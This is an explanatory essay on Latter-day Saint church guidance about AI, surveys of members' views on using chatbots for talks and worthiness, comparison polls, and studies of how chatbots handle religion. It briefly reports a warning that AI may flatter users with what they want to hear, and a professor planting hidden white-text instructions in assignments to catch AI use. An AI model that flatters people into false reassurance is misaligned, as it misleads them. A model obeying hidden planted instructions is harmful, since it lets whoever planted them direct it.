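Bednar raised the subject in January 2024 at Brigham Young University (BYU), which the church owns. *Consider the Wondrous Works of God* (Bednar, 2024) is mostly about the spiritual value of work and discusses AI only near the end. Bednar told students that AI could help them receive "magnificent blessings" but could also "diminish and suffocate" their moral agency. Latter-day Saints believe God gave people moral agency, the power to choose and act for oneself, so that they could learn. Bednar urged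 students to be agents who act rather than objects that other forces act upon. He said that personal revelation takes sustained work and that there are no spiritual shortcuts.

In March 2024 Gong presented seven principles on AI to church employees. In the church's *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence*, most of them are promises about what "the Church will" do, such as protect sacred and personal information, test what AI produces, and use AI to "support and not supplant" people's connection with God. According to the church (2024), John C. Pingree, the official who introduced the principles with Gong, said they were for the workforce but might also help members.

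Bednar discussed AI at much greater length in a November 2024 address to young adults at BYU–Idaho. Church News' *Elder Bednar counsels young adults on artificial intelligence, moral agency* (2024) reported that he compared AI boyfriends and girlfriends to carbon monoxide because they silently kill real relationships. The church's *An Apostolic Invitation* (2024) records him saying that AI, however sophisticated, could never bear witness of God or sanctify people who have repented. But he told his audience not to fear AI or hide from it. Deseret News (2024) quoted him accepting its help with gathering information, critiquing his thinking and evaluating his writing style, though he would not let it draft his talks.

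In March 2025 the church added an AI search assistant to its online General Handbook. The assistant summarizes passages relevant to a user's question, so members can ask it about the rules on temple recommends or repentance. The church advised users to check the answers against the links provided, Church News (2025) reported.

Gong gave several speeches on AI in 2025. In August he told an audience at BYU that AI "is not God and cannot be God", according to the church (2025). In October he warned a summit in Rome about depending too much on AI for companionship, life guidance or emotional support, in *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Gong, 2025). He expressed sympathy for people who spend hours a day confiding in chatbots, and called the practice "soliloquy masquerading as dialogue". In November, at the Salt Lake City conference where Miles and Cardon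 presented their early results, he explained how the church would limit its own use of AI.

The handbook section followed on December 16. LDS365, a website about the church's online resources, reprinted it in full. The section begins with instructions to members not to use AI to create or spread anything false, misleading, illegal or harmful, and to check its output for accuracy. It describes AI as a useful tool for learning and teaching, but not a substitute for divine inspiration, individual effort, or relationships with God and other people.

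The section ends with four principles, which the church's *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says apply to church assignments:

- Members who use AI should do so in positive ways that uphold the church's standards.
- AI can help with research, editing and translation, but cannot replace the work and spiritual guidance that go into talks, lessons, prayers and blessings.
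- Leaders should not rely on AI to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters.
- Nobody should enter church records, members' personal data or confidential communications into AI tools from outside the church.

Gong gave the fullest advice on private life in an hour-long video in June 2026. He said AI "can answer questions, but it cannot answer prayers", and invited anyone tempted to "confide more in a chatbot than in a parent, leader or friend" to contact a real person that day, according to the church (2026). Deseret News (2026) reported that he saw a "gray area" when people think AI can counsel them on which job to take or whom to marry. His advice was, "Let AI inform, but you decide with the Lord."

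### The case against AI as a spiritual authority

Bednar and Gong say that AI has no spirit, cannot enter into covenants, and cannot give revelation. They also say that it can replace other people and the effort through which people grow.

Latter-day Saints believe that everyone lived before birth as a spirit child of God, and that God binds himself to people through covenants. Gong said in November that AI algorithms "do not love, bless or relate to us by divine covenant", Deseret News reported. A chatbot can explain a covenant, but it cannot make a promise to God or answer for breaking one. Gong's claim is about what AI is, so progress in AI does not weaken it. He said that even a superintelligence would not be God.

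The scriptures have no spirit either, though, and members consult them regularly. So AI's lack of a spirit is a good reason not to treat it as an authority or a covenant partner, but it gives members little reason to avoid using AI to learn what the church teaches.

The argument about revelation depends on where an answer comes from. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to marry her boyfriend and also prays about it, and gets a yes both times. The chatbot's advice might be excellent, but for a believer only the answer to prayer tells her what God wants. Gong's guidance seems to allow her to consider the chatbot's advice before she prays. He objects to treating AI as a source of divine inspiration, and called this a "counterfeit".

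Members could easily make that mistake, because they expect revelation to come as thoughts and feelings. Someone who feels guilty, types out what happened and gets a kind reply will probably feel better, and might take that relief for reassurance from the Holy Ghost. Gong warned in Rome that AI may become very good at telling people what they want to hear. LDS Living's *Worried about AI?* (2026) quotes him as saying in the 2026 video that God is not a chatbot. Neither apostle seems to have explicitly connected flattery with false reassurance, but the connection makes their warning about revelation considerably stronger.

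Bednar illustrated his argument about effort with a member who asks AI for a Sunday talk and has one within minutes. He asked whether that member really has what they need. Preparing a talk is supposed to change the person who gives it, so his objection would apply however good the AI's talk was.

Not all effort is equally valuable, however. Few people grow spiritually by hunting for a half-remembered verse, and Bednar accepts using AI to gather information. In remarks quoted in KSL's *BYU professor says AI can strengthen faith*, Gong distinguished AI that tutors people to improve their understanding from AI that just does their homework. The same distinction could apply to worthiness. A chatbot that asks a member hard questions about her conduct may help her examine it, while one that tells her she has done nothing wrong lets her avoid doing so.

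The argument about relationships is the easiest to test. Bednar said AI companions appeal to people partly because they are always available and lack the complexities of real relationships. A friend might be hurt by what you say, refuse to excuse it, or visit the next day. If people who confide in chatbots talk less to friends and bishops, the apostles are right to worry. But some may use a chatbot to prepare for a conversation with a church leader, as Coates thinks LDSBot's users do.

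Gong's advice to contact someone who "knows and loves you" also depends on having such a person available and feeling safe talking to them. A member with a serious sin to confess may be afraid of her bishop.

### Rules for the church and advice to members

The church has set its firmest limits on its own use of AI. Gong said in November 2025 that the church does not use AI-generated images of Heavenly Father or Jesus Christ and will not clone its leaders' voices. He also said it asks speakers at general conference, the twice-yearly meeting where leaders address all members, not to use AI for first drafts or final versions. He explained that members should be able to trust that those messages are inspired.

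He set no such rule for ordinary members' talks, though he said members would not grow spiritually if AI wrote their talks for them. The handbook's guidance on talks also describes what AI can and cannot replace, and it does not ban AI-written drafts outright.

The table sorts the main uses. Some of the placements are matters of judgement, because leaders mostly say "should" or "please".

| | The church, its leaders and conference speakers | Ordinary members |
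|---|---|---|
| Encouraged | Family history work, translation, help finding approved church sources | Learning, and finding trustworthy sources |
| Permitted with conditions | Other office work, with checks for accuracy and protection of personal information | Research, editing and translation for talks and lessons, with the member doing the spiritual preparation |
| Discouraged | Most AI-generated images, though departments can request exceptions; relying on AI to advise members on sensitive matters | Having AI write a talk; relying on it for life guidance or emotional support; confiding in it more than in people |
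| Ruled out | AI images of God or Christ, cloned voices of leaders, AI drafts of conference talks | Creating or spreading false or harmful material; entering confidential church information into outside AI tools |

Deseret News similarly lists the seven principles from 2024 as guidance for employees and the four from the handbook as guidance for church assignments. Most active members have such assignments, which include teaching, giving talks and other unpaid posts. One of the four principles can therefore apply to a member when she prepares a Sunday lesson, while only the general advice applies when she asks a chatbot about her own life.

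### Does any of this cover confession?

Neither the handbook's section on AI nor the 2024 principles mention worthiness, repentance or confession. Bednar came closer when he said that AI cannot sanctify people who have repented, but sanctification is something God does after repentance, and a bishop cannot do it either. Gong's advice about confiding in chatbots is more relevant, especially because he named a "leader" among the people members might talk to instead. But his warning was for people who felt tempted to confide *more* in a chatbot than in a person, so it does not rule out confiding in one.

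The thirty-year-old woman who has slept with her boyfriend and needs a new temple recommend could ask the handbook's search assistant whether she has to tell the bishop. She would be using a church tool for its intended purpose. If she asked ChatGPT instead and checked the answer, she would still be doing roughly what the handbook recommends.

Suppose she then tells ChatGPT the whole story and asks whether she is worthy to attend her sister's wedding. This seems to fall in Gong's gray area, because she wants counsel on a personal question and not just information. No rule forbids her to ask. If the conversation helps her work out what to say to the bishop, she doesn't seem to have ignored any of the leaders' warnings.

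If she decides the chatbot has settled the matter and never sees the bishop, she breaks the much older rule about confessing serious sins but doesn't go against anything the leaders have said about AI.

The handbook is stricter with bishops than with members. Under the fourth principle, a bishop should not put confidential communications into outside tools, so he should not paste a member's confession into ChatGPT. He also should not rely on AI for advice to give her about a sensitive matter. The church has made no similar rule against a member sharing her own confession with an AI company.

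### Are members defying their leaders?

Apostles have warned about AI, but they allow roughly what The Salt Lake Tribune called a "spiritual sidekick". The Tribune wrote that a growing number of members have no problem using AI this way despite the warnings. Gong said in the 2026 video that technology can help people deepen their relationship with God, as long as they rely on the Holy Ghost, practice wisdom and choose trusted sources, according to Church News (2026). On a Church News podcast about his teaching, the Deseret News reporter Tad Walch suggested using AI to study scripture and learn more from conference talks. At least half of every group in the survey approved of AI for gospel study, which is in line with this advice.

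Members who approve of using AI for family history also agree with their leaders, because the church's 2024 announcement listed family history among AI's opportunities. "Preparing" a talk with AI is acceptable if it means research or editing. Most respondents approved of having AI "write" the talk, which conflicts with what Bednar and Gong taught and is the clearest disagreement between members and leaders in the survey.

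Whether an AI coach for spiritual growth conflicts with the handbook depends on what the coach does. The handbook rules out using AI as a substitute for the effort and inspiration that growth requires, but a coach might only remind someone to read and pray. Asking AI for advice on ethical dilemmas is close to Gong's gray area, and whether it conflicts with his counsel depends on whether the person or the AI makes the decision. The same is true of discussing worthiness with AI.

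Approval rose most on ethics and worthiness, where the leaders' guidance was vaguest, so some members may simply have been using their own judgement.

Respondents also could not have defied church leaders without knowing what the leaders had said. Bednar's 2024 address was for young adults, Gong gave his Rome speech to an outside audience, and many members have probably never read the handbook's section on AI. Some respondents surely knew the guidance and disagreed with it. Others may have thought they were following it, or may never have heard it.

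The newspaper's reading still has some merit. Latter-day Saints regard apostles as prophets, so apostolic advice carries weight even when it is not a rule. A listener could infer that Gong would rather she talked to a person about worthiness, even though he did not mention it. The survey suggests that many members either did not draw that conclusion or did not find it persuasive.

### Latter-day Saints who see more room for AI

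Some of the most enthusiastic proposals have come from inside the church's institutions. Kim B. Clark, a retired senior leader who once ran the church's education system, spoke at the Salt Lake City conference on the same day as Gong and suggested giving the system's students a custom AI tutor and coach. Deseret News reported that he compared a safe version to the Liahona, a compass that God provides in the Book of Mormon, and said the tutor could be used for "counseling, correcting and guiding".

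Clark's reason was educational. He thought personalized feedback could help each student learn deeply. The tutor would respond after students had done their own reading and written their own essays, and the coach would help only after they had tried to apply what they had learned, for example in an internship. The church's education system would control the AI, train it on gospel principles as well as course material, and limit what it could discuss.

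These conditions address Bednar's worry about effort quite well, and Gong has said he approves of AI that tutors. Gong would probably be less comfortable with the compass comparison, because in his own speech that day he said the church would try to avoid language suggesting that AI has spiritual capacity or divine authority. Clark may have meant only that God could inspire the people who built the system, but a student who thinks of a chatbot as a modern Liahona might well give its advice more authority than Gong would like. Clark also says little about worthiness in his plan, because he was proposing help with study and practical work.

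Tyler Griffin, an associate dean of religious education at BYU, came to a similar view after trying to catch students who cheated with AI. He told KSL that he had hidden instructions in his assignments, using white text that AI could read but students could not see. This worked, but it made him feel like a policeman, or worse, in a class about religion. He now tells students what they lose by having AI do their work, which he compares to having someone else do their push-ups.

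Griffin recommends that students start with their own question, then use AI to find relevant scriptures and talks. He described AI as a gift from God that can be a learning advisor, a mentor or a friend. Calling it a gift is fairly orthodox. In his November 2024 address, Bednar quoted the nineteenth-century church president Brigham Young as saying that every true and useful discovery comes by revelation from God. The word "friend" is harder to reconcile with the apostles' teaching. Gong has warned against treating AI as human, and in the 2026 video he contrasted talking to an algorithm with talking to a human friend. But Griffin was talking about help with learning, so he and the apostles may differ mostly in wording.

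The Mormon Transhumanist Association goes much further. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities, and the association's members see that project as compatible with their faith. In *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that also appears on the association's website, Lincoln Cannon (2025) praises Gong's July 2025 speech in Istanbul but argues that people should treat AI as a "spirit child" that may one day gain moral agency and become a fellow creator. Gong has not endorsed that conclusion.

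Cannon's argument starts from Latter-day Saint scripture, in which God organized people out of intelligence that had always existed, and they gained moral agency only later, in Eden. He infers that agency comes in degrees and can grow. He argues that if people are now organizing a new kind of intelligence, they may be doing for AI what God did for them, and they owe it guidance instead of exploitation. He agrees with Gong that AI is not God and that worshipping it would be idolatry.

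Gong's published speeches suggest how he might reply. In Rome he quoted a scripture that says intelligence "was not created or made, neither indeed can be", and argued that divine intelligence can never be artificial. He also stressed that a human soul consists of both spirit and body. The scripture alone does not refute Cannon, who agrees that intelligence is uncreated and claims only that people might organize it. It is harder for Cannon to explain why assembling computer hardware and software would organize any of that eternal intelligence. He assumes that it could when he draws an analogy with God's creation of humanity, but he does not show why.

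Even if Cannon is right about AI's future, moral agency would not authorize a chatbot to hear confessions on the church's behalf. Most Latter-day Saints have moral agency but cannot do this, because the church gives that duty to people in particular offices, such as bishop.

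## Are Latter-day Saints unusual, and why are active believers more open?

Latter-day Saints do not seem much more open to AI in religious life than other American believers. The main national surveys did not ask about worthiness or confession, so the rise from 17% to 29% cannot be compared directly with national figures. But pollsters have asked about spiritual growth, sermons and religious advice, mostly in the same year as the study's first wave.

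### What other believers say

The closest comparison is Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026). In November 2025, Barna, a faith research company, asked US adults how much they would trust AI's advice in different areas of life. Among practicing Christians, 48% would completely or somewhat trust its advice on growing spiritually. That same fall, about 40% of Latter-day Saints accepted the idea of an AI coach for spiritual growth. Trusting advice is somewhat different from accepting a coach, but these results don't suggest that Latter-day Saints were more enthusiastic.

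Many of the Christians in Barna's survey were also worried about AI. Among practicing Christians, 83% were concerned about it misinterpreting scripture, 72% about it replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders, and 65% about it acting as a replacement for God. Latter-day Saints showed a similar mix of approval and worry in 2025.

Latter-day Saints do look more permissive about sermons. Lifeway Research asked Protestants who attend church at least monthly whether they saw "nothing wrong" with their pastor using AI to help prepare sermons. Of these, 44% agreed, 43% disagreed and the rest were unsure. Among Latter-day Saints, 64% approved of using AI to write a talk, which sounds like more AI involvement than "help". The difference may arise because many Protestants pay a pastor to write sermons and might feel shortchanged by a machine-written one, while a Latter-day Saint talk is usually written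 by an unpaid member with another job.

Opposition looks much stronger in Pew's results. In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) asked how much of a role AI should play in "advising people about their faith in God". Only 3% of adults said a big role and 8% a small one, while 73% said none and 16% were not sure. Religion was the least popular of the ten uses Pew asked about, behind even judging whether two people could fall in love (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*).

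| Survey | Dates | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 9–15, 2025 | 2,518 US adults from a randomly recruited panel | How much of a role AI should play in "advising people about their faith in God" | 11% some role, 73% none |
| Lifeway Research | September 2–7, 2025 | 1,200 Protestant churchgoers from an online panel | Whether they agreed that there was "nothing wrong" with their pastor using AI to help prepare sermons | 44% agree |
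| Barna | November 2025 | 1,514 US adults, online with quotas | How much they would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually | 48% of practicing Christians completely or somewhat |
| Barna | November 2025 | The same 1,514 adults | Whether spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's | 30% of adults and 34% of practicing Christians agree |

### How 11% and 30% can both be right

Pew found that 11% of adults wanted AI to have any role in advising people about faith. Five months later, Barna found that 30% considered AI's spiritual advice as trustworthy as a pastor's. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions and the samples, since opinion is unlikely to have shifted that far so quickly.

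Pew asked what AI should do for people in general. Someone can find a chatbot helpful and still think society would be better off if people took their religious questions elsewhere. Pew also let people avoid taking a side by answering "not sure."

Barna's question compared AI with pastors, so people could agree because they think highly of AI or because they think poorly of pastors. An atheist who thinks both are worthless as spiritual guides could agree that they are equally trustworthy. Christianity Daily reported that 27% of non-Christians agreed, slightly fewer than the 29% of non-practicing Christians. Some of that 27% may have agreed because they think poorly of pastors.

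The two organizations also find respondents differently. Pew recruits its panel by mail from randomly chosen addresses. Barna used online quotas, which match the sample to the population on traits such as sex and age but do not ensure that the people in each group are typical of that group. If Barna's sample included more careless respondents who agree with everything, that would raise its figure.

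Wording can make a large difference even when the panel stays the same. Pew has asked its panel about AI and emotional distress in three ways. In June 2025, 46% thought AI should play at least a small role in mental health support (Kennedy and colleagues). *Americans and AI 2026* found that one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In June 2026, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said the reverse (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*). A headline writer could use these results to say that Americans are open to AI support, rarely use it, or think it does harm.

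The Latter-day Saint survey asked whether it is appropriate to discuss worthiness with AI. The question is more personal than Pew's question about faith because it uses the word "my", but respondents didn't have to rank a chatbot against their bishop. A Latter-day Saint could approve of discussing worthiness with AI and still reject Barna's statement about pastors.

The date also matters because Americans have been taking up AI quickly. Christianity Today's *AI Preachers and Teachers?* (2024) cites a 2024 American Bible Society study in which 68% of people did not think AI could help with their spiritual practices and 58% did not think it would aid moral reasoning. Gottfried and colleagues found that ChatGPT's reach among US adults has since grown, from 34% in 2025 to 44% in early 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly between those surveys. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and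 Anderson, 2026) reported that 65% of adults in May 2026 had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Latter-day Saints presumably took up AI too, so their changing views on ethics and worthiness may be part of a national trend. But none of these pollsters has published results for the same question about AI and faith from both fall 2025 and fall 2026.

Barna found that about a third of practicing Christians had asked AI for spiritual guidance or asked it questions about the Bible in the previous month, well below the 48% who would trust it with their spiritual growth. OpenAI says its chatbot ChatGPT receives more than 70 million requests about religion each week. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how the company recognizes and counts such requests for minority faiths. Even at face value, that number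 is modest. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so if every religious request came from a different person, only about 8% of users would have made one.

### Are other active believers more open too?

Other surveys give some support to the finding that the members keenest on AI are also the most active in the church.

Barna found that 44% of practicing Christians use AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 29% of non-practicing Christians and 31% of all adults. The 15-point gap between practicing and non-practicing Christians is too large to be due to chance. The two groups differ much less on whether AI's advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's, with 34% of practicing and 29% of non-practicing Christians agreeing. If the sample included 400 practicing and 600 non-practicing Christians, the margin of error on that difference would be about 6 points,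 so there may be no real difference.

Lifeway Research found the opposite pattern. Among the churchgoers it surveyed, 42% of those who attended at least four times a month accepted a pastor's use of AI for sermons, compared with 48% of those who attended less. Acceptance was also lower among people with strongly evangelical beliefs, at 40%, compared with 49% among others. The most committed Protestants were also a little more likely to worry about AI's influence on Christianity.

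These results can be reconciled because Lifeway asked about the pastor's use of AI, while Barna asked about people's own. A devout Protestant might use ChatGPT every day and still want a sermon that the pastor has prayed and struggled over. But Lifeway surveyed only people who go to church at least monthly, so its results can't be used to compare regular churchgoers with people who rarely go.

### Religious people and moral advice from AI

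*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence. There were good reasons to expect religious people to avoid AI on moral questions. The Vatican has cautioned against substituting artifacts for God, and an AI "priest" on Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of launch after a public backlash. Earlier studies had also found that exposure to robot preachers weakened people's religious commitment.

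The psychologists ran two studies through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first had 348 American participants in March 2025, and the second had 347 that September. Both samples were balanced by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The psychologists pre-registered both studies by posting their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present an unexpected result as one they had predicted.

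Participants reported how often they prayed and attended services, each on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The researchers averaged the two answers into a score for religious behavior. Participants used the same scale to answer the main question, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?"

More religious people tended to ask AI for moral advice more often. The correlation was 0.31 in the first study and 0.33 in the second, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that differences in religious behavior go along with only 10% or 11% of the variation in how often people asked, so religious behavior is a weak guide to what any one person does. Many devout people in the sample presumably never asked a chatbot about morality.

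The link held after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, social status and political views. In both studies, each extra point of religious behavior was associated with about 0.3 more points of AI advice-seeking. Someone who prays and worships daily would score almost two points higher on the seven-point scale than an otherwise similar person who never does either.

The analysis did not adjust for how much people use AI in general. That is a serious omission, because practicing Christians in Barna's survey used AI more for everything. Someone who uses a chatbot all day will ask it about right and wrong more often than someone who uses one twice a year, whatever their religion.

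The shared answer scale may also have inflated the result. Some people tend to pick high numbers on any scale, and here they would look both pious and keen on AI. When the researchers used a differently worded question that asked people how religious they were, the correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.27. Another possible explanation for the drop, which the researchers favor, is that behavior may be a better measure of religiosity. They excluded people who failed attention checks, so careless answers are probably not the whole explanation.

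### What connects the two

Zheng and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which tests whether a third factor might explain the link between two others. They suspected, for example, that religious people get into the habit of asking for moral advice and extend that habit to chatbots.

In the March study, each extra point of religious behavior was associated with 0.256 more points of general advice-seeking, measured across 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. Among people who were equally religious and alike on the other factors in the model, each extra point of general advice-seeking was associated with 0.882 more points of asking AI. Multiplying the two gives 0.226, which is the part of the link between religious behavior and asking AI that runs through general advice-seeking. The total link is about 0.316, so this part makes up roughly 70% of it.

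The table gives the results for each factor that the researchers included in their final models.

| Path from religious behavior to asking AI for moral advice | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking moral advice in general | 0.226 | 0.162 |
| Seeing AI as a trusted moral authority | 0.067 | 0.081 |
| Open-mindedness about moral issues | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Seeing AI as humanlike | Not measured | 0.010 |
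| Deference to authority | Not measured | −0.006 |
| Left unexplained | 0.026 | 0.106 |

Only the paths through advice-seeking and AI's authority were statistically significant. The habit of seeking advice mattered most both times, although its share of the total fell to about 45% in September.

There is weaker evidence that active believers are more open because they see AI as a moral authority. In September, more religious people were somewhat more likely to see it that way, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background factors. The explanation is still interesting, because many ordinary believers seem willing to let AI settle religious questions. Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* reports that 26% of practicing Christians in Barna's survey wanted AI to say which interpretation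 of a disputed Bible passage is best, and another one in five wanted it to give only the most widely accepted one. Among pastors, the figures were 10% and 5%.

These findings cannot establish that religion causes people to consult AI, because the researchers measured everything at the same time and cannot tell what came first. People who like asking for advice may be drawn to both churches and chatbots, in which case religion would not be causing the habit. The mediation analysis would still give the same numbers, because the researcher chooses which variables to treat as causes before doing the calculation. Pre-registration doesn't help with this problem. A randomized experiment would, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to be devout.

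The results may not apply to Latter-day Saints. They make up only about 2% of American adults, so the two studies together probably included no more than about 14 of them.

### Instead of the bishop, or as well?

If religious people consult AI because they consult everybody, a chatbot is more likely to supplement the bishop than replace him. Zheng and colleagues favor this interpretation. Their September study found a stronger link between religious behavior and asking AI among people with better access to other sources of moral advice. If AI were a substitute, we would expect religious people to rely on it most when they had nobody else to ask.

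That result did not hold up when the researchers measured religiosity or interest in AI advice in other ways, so I give it only modest weight. It also concerns moral advice in general rather than confession. People might discuss a dilemma at work with a friend, a pastor and a chatbot, but tell only the chatbot about an affair.

### Do people tell machines more?

People might plausibly tell a chatbot things they'd be ashamed to tell a person, since they don't have to worry about gossip or see a disappointed face. *It's only a computer* (2014), by Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues, offers some older experimental support for this. Participants answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed a computer was running it, and others believed a human operator was. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing, and observers rated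 them as more willing to open up.

That experiment predates modern chatbots, and the participants were strangers to the interviewer either way. A bishop should make the effect stronger because he knows the member's family, will see the member next Sunday, and can suspend their temple recommend.

More recent research has mostly looked at how people feel about the replies they get rather than how much they reveal. Zheng and colleagues cite several examples. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI can help people feel heard, but less so when they know the reply came from AI. Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) found that outside evaluators judged AI's responses more compassionate than those of expert humans. Wenger and colleagues (2026) found that people chose to receive empathy from humans even though they rated AI's empathy more highly.

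These findings suggest that people would turn to a machine when they mainly want to avoid embarrassment, and to a person when they want someone to care. A member with a guilty secret may well want both. She might tell a chatbot first because it is easier, but still need to hear from someone who knows her that she is not a bad person.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether fear of negative judgement could explain why more religious participants made greater use of AI. It could not, because they were no more afraid of being judged than other participants. But the questionnaire measured how much people worry about others' opinions in general, and someone who rarely worries about them can still dread a particular conversation with the bishop. The researchers dropped this factor before testing whether fearful people ask AI more often, whatever their religion, so that question remains open.

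Fear of judgement does not explain well why religious Americans ask AI for moral advice, but it could still explain why some Latter-day Saints would discuss worthiness with it. The most active members arguably have the most to lose from confessing to a bishop, because they are more likely to hold a temple recommend and a visible position in their ward.

### Explaining the Latter-day Saint pattern

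The link between activity and openness to AI may partly reflect who answered the survey. Some of it could come from the respondents BYU–Idaho students recruited, and some from people who tend to agree with any statement. Barna's practicing Christians expressed more trust in AI than other Christians in nearly every area of life, and were also more likely than the general public to worry about it misreading scripture. The group may have contained more people who say yes to whatever they are asked, or devout people may use AI more and care more about scripture. I give the second explanation more weight, partly because 60% of the practicing Christians rejected the statement that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's, but the first is hard to rule out.

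Age may explain part of the link between being a Silicon Saint and being active in church, but it can't easily explain all of it. Silicon Saints are younger than other members, and younger people are more open to AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT. In Barna's survey, millennials were the generation most likely to rate AI's spiritual advice as highly as a pastor's, at 44%. But suppose that 70% of Silicon Saints were under 45, compared with 40% of other members. For age alone to produce the 14-point gap in activity between the two groups, members under 45 would have to be 47 points more likely than older members to be very active. A difference that large is hard to believe, except perhaps in a sample full of students from a church university. In Zheng's studies, the link with religion also remained after adjusting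 for age.

Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to have a negative effect on society and on themselves, according to Gottfried and colleagues. This also counts against the idea that familiarity breeds trust, because young adults are among the people most familiar with AI. The Compartmentalizers don't fit that idea well either, since they too use AI often. Familiarity evidently isn't enough to make someone a Silicon Saint, but it may be closer to a precondition, because few people will discuss their worthiness with a chatbot if they have never used one for anything else.

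Active members have an unusual reason to become familiar with AI, because they write the talks, teach the classes and run the programs themselves, usually in the evenings. AI is very useful to a member who has to prepare a Sunday school lesson the night before. Less active members rarely have to do this work. This explanation fits the high approval of AI for talks. It would also explain why activity is more clearly linked to openness among Latter-day Saints than among the Protestants Lifeway surveyed, most of whom only listen to the sermon.

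Protestant pastors are a possible counterexample, because they have more religious work than other believers. Yet Barna found that only 16% often use AI in their personal lives, and an earlier Barna release reported that only 12% would trust it with spiritual growth. But pastors are trained for religious work and have professional reasons to be wary of a machine that does it. Christianity Daily also reported that more than 41% use AI for Bible study or sermon preparation. Workload may lead people to use AI for religious tasks without making them trust it as a spiritual guide.

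Among Latter-day Saints, too, a heavy load of lessons can explain why an active member asks ChatGPT for scriptures about forgiveness, but not why she would ask it whether she has been forgiven.

The habit of seeking advice explains that better. Active members regularly discuss their conduct with a bishop, and the church teaches them to study a question, consult trustworthy sources and pray before deciding. Members who already examine their lives this way may see a chatbot as another place to think something through. They may also hear encouragement, such as Tyler Griffin's remarks to KSL, alongside the warnings.

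This seems to me the most plausible explanation for openness about worthiness, while workload probably better explains the openness about talks and lessons. But almost all the support for the first explanation comes from people of other faiths. Miles and Cardon could test it by asking members how often they seek moral advice from bishops, family and friends. If it is right, the members most willing to discuss their worthiness with a chatbot should also be among those who talk to their bishops most.

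## What does a chatbot say about guilt or a moral dilemma?

The moral advice of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude comes from different sources than that of a bishop, who can draw on scripture, the General Handbook and what he knows of the member when he hears about a guilty conscience.

A chatbot's developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous number of web pages and books. These include sermons, advice columns and many arguments between strangers about who was in the wrong, so the model learns what people tend to write when someone admits a mistake. David Wingate, a computer scientist at BYU, said on a podcast produced by Sinai and Synapses that a second phase is meant to fix the problems left by the first. In this phase, people or other models usually rate different answers, and the developers train the model to produce more answers like those that score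 well. They also write principles for the model to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

The advice also depends on how users tell their story. Someone who writes that her sister is furious "because I told the truth" has already judged the quarrel in her own favor. The chatbot can ask her questions, but it can't ask her sister for the other side.

### The church's part in testing chatbots

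Much of the recent evidence on how chatbots handle religion comes from the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI, or CEFE-AI. Its researchers work at BYU, Baylor (a Baptist university), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). The idea came from the Latter-day Saint church, according to Sinai and Synapses. Gong announced the group in Rome in October 2025 and introduced its first three studies in Athens on May 26, 2026, as Walker (2026) reported in *Do AI Models Omit Religion?*

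The B.H. Roberts Foundation, which runs LDSBot, helped fund the work, and its director, Josh Coates, co-wrote two of the papers. CEFE-AI (2026) says in its slides that it is neither a proselytizing effort nor the arbiter of a "single truth". The group has published its methods, so others can check them. Still, the people who chose the questions had reason to expect that religion would be missing from the answers, and to be bothered if it was.

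Few other researchers have studied religious bias in language models. One of the three studies, *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied* (Carty, Fulda and Reade, 2026), reviewed more than 12,000 papers on bias in these models. Only 0.2% of them dealt with religious bias, according to BYU, which would be about 25 papers.

### How often do answers mention religion?

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions to 27 models. The questions were on topics like grief, forgiveness and infidelity, but not about religion itself. Most came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT. The researchers gave the models no instructions and no information about the user.

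Another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored each answer on whether it mentioned religion. The standard was very low, since an answer got full credit for naming any religion, a religious practice such as prayer, or a religious leader.

The researchers also asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect an answer to each question to mention religion. Each person rated ten questions on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reported that people expected answers to mention religion 45% to 59% of the time, depending on the topic, while models mentioned it 5% to 16% of the time. Deseret News (2026) gave an even lower figure for models on existential questions.

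| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% | Axios |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% | Axios |
| Existential questions | 53% | 3% | Deseret News |
| Personal ethics | 45% | 5% | Axios |

Models mentioned religion about 8% of the time, averaged across topics. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI, did so most often. Wingate said on the podcast that other companies might have suppressed religion during the second phase of training. He added that he had no evidence of this and that Grok's lead might be chance.

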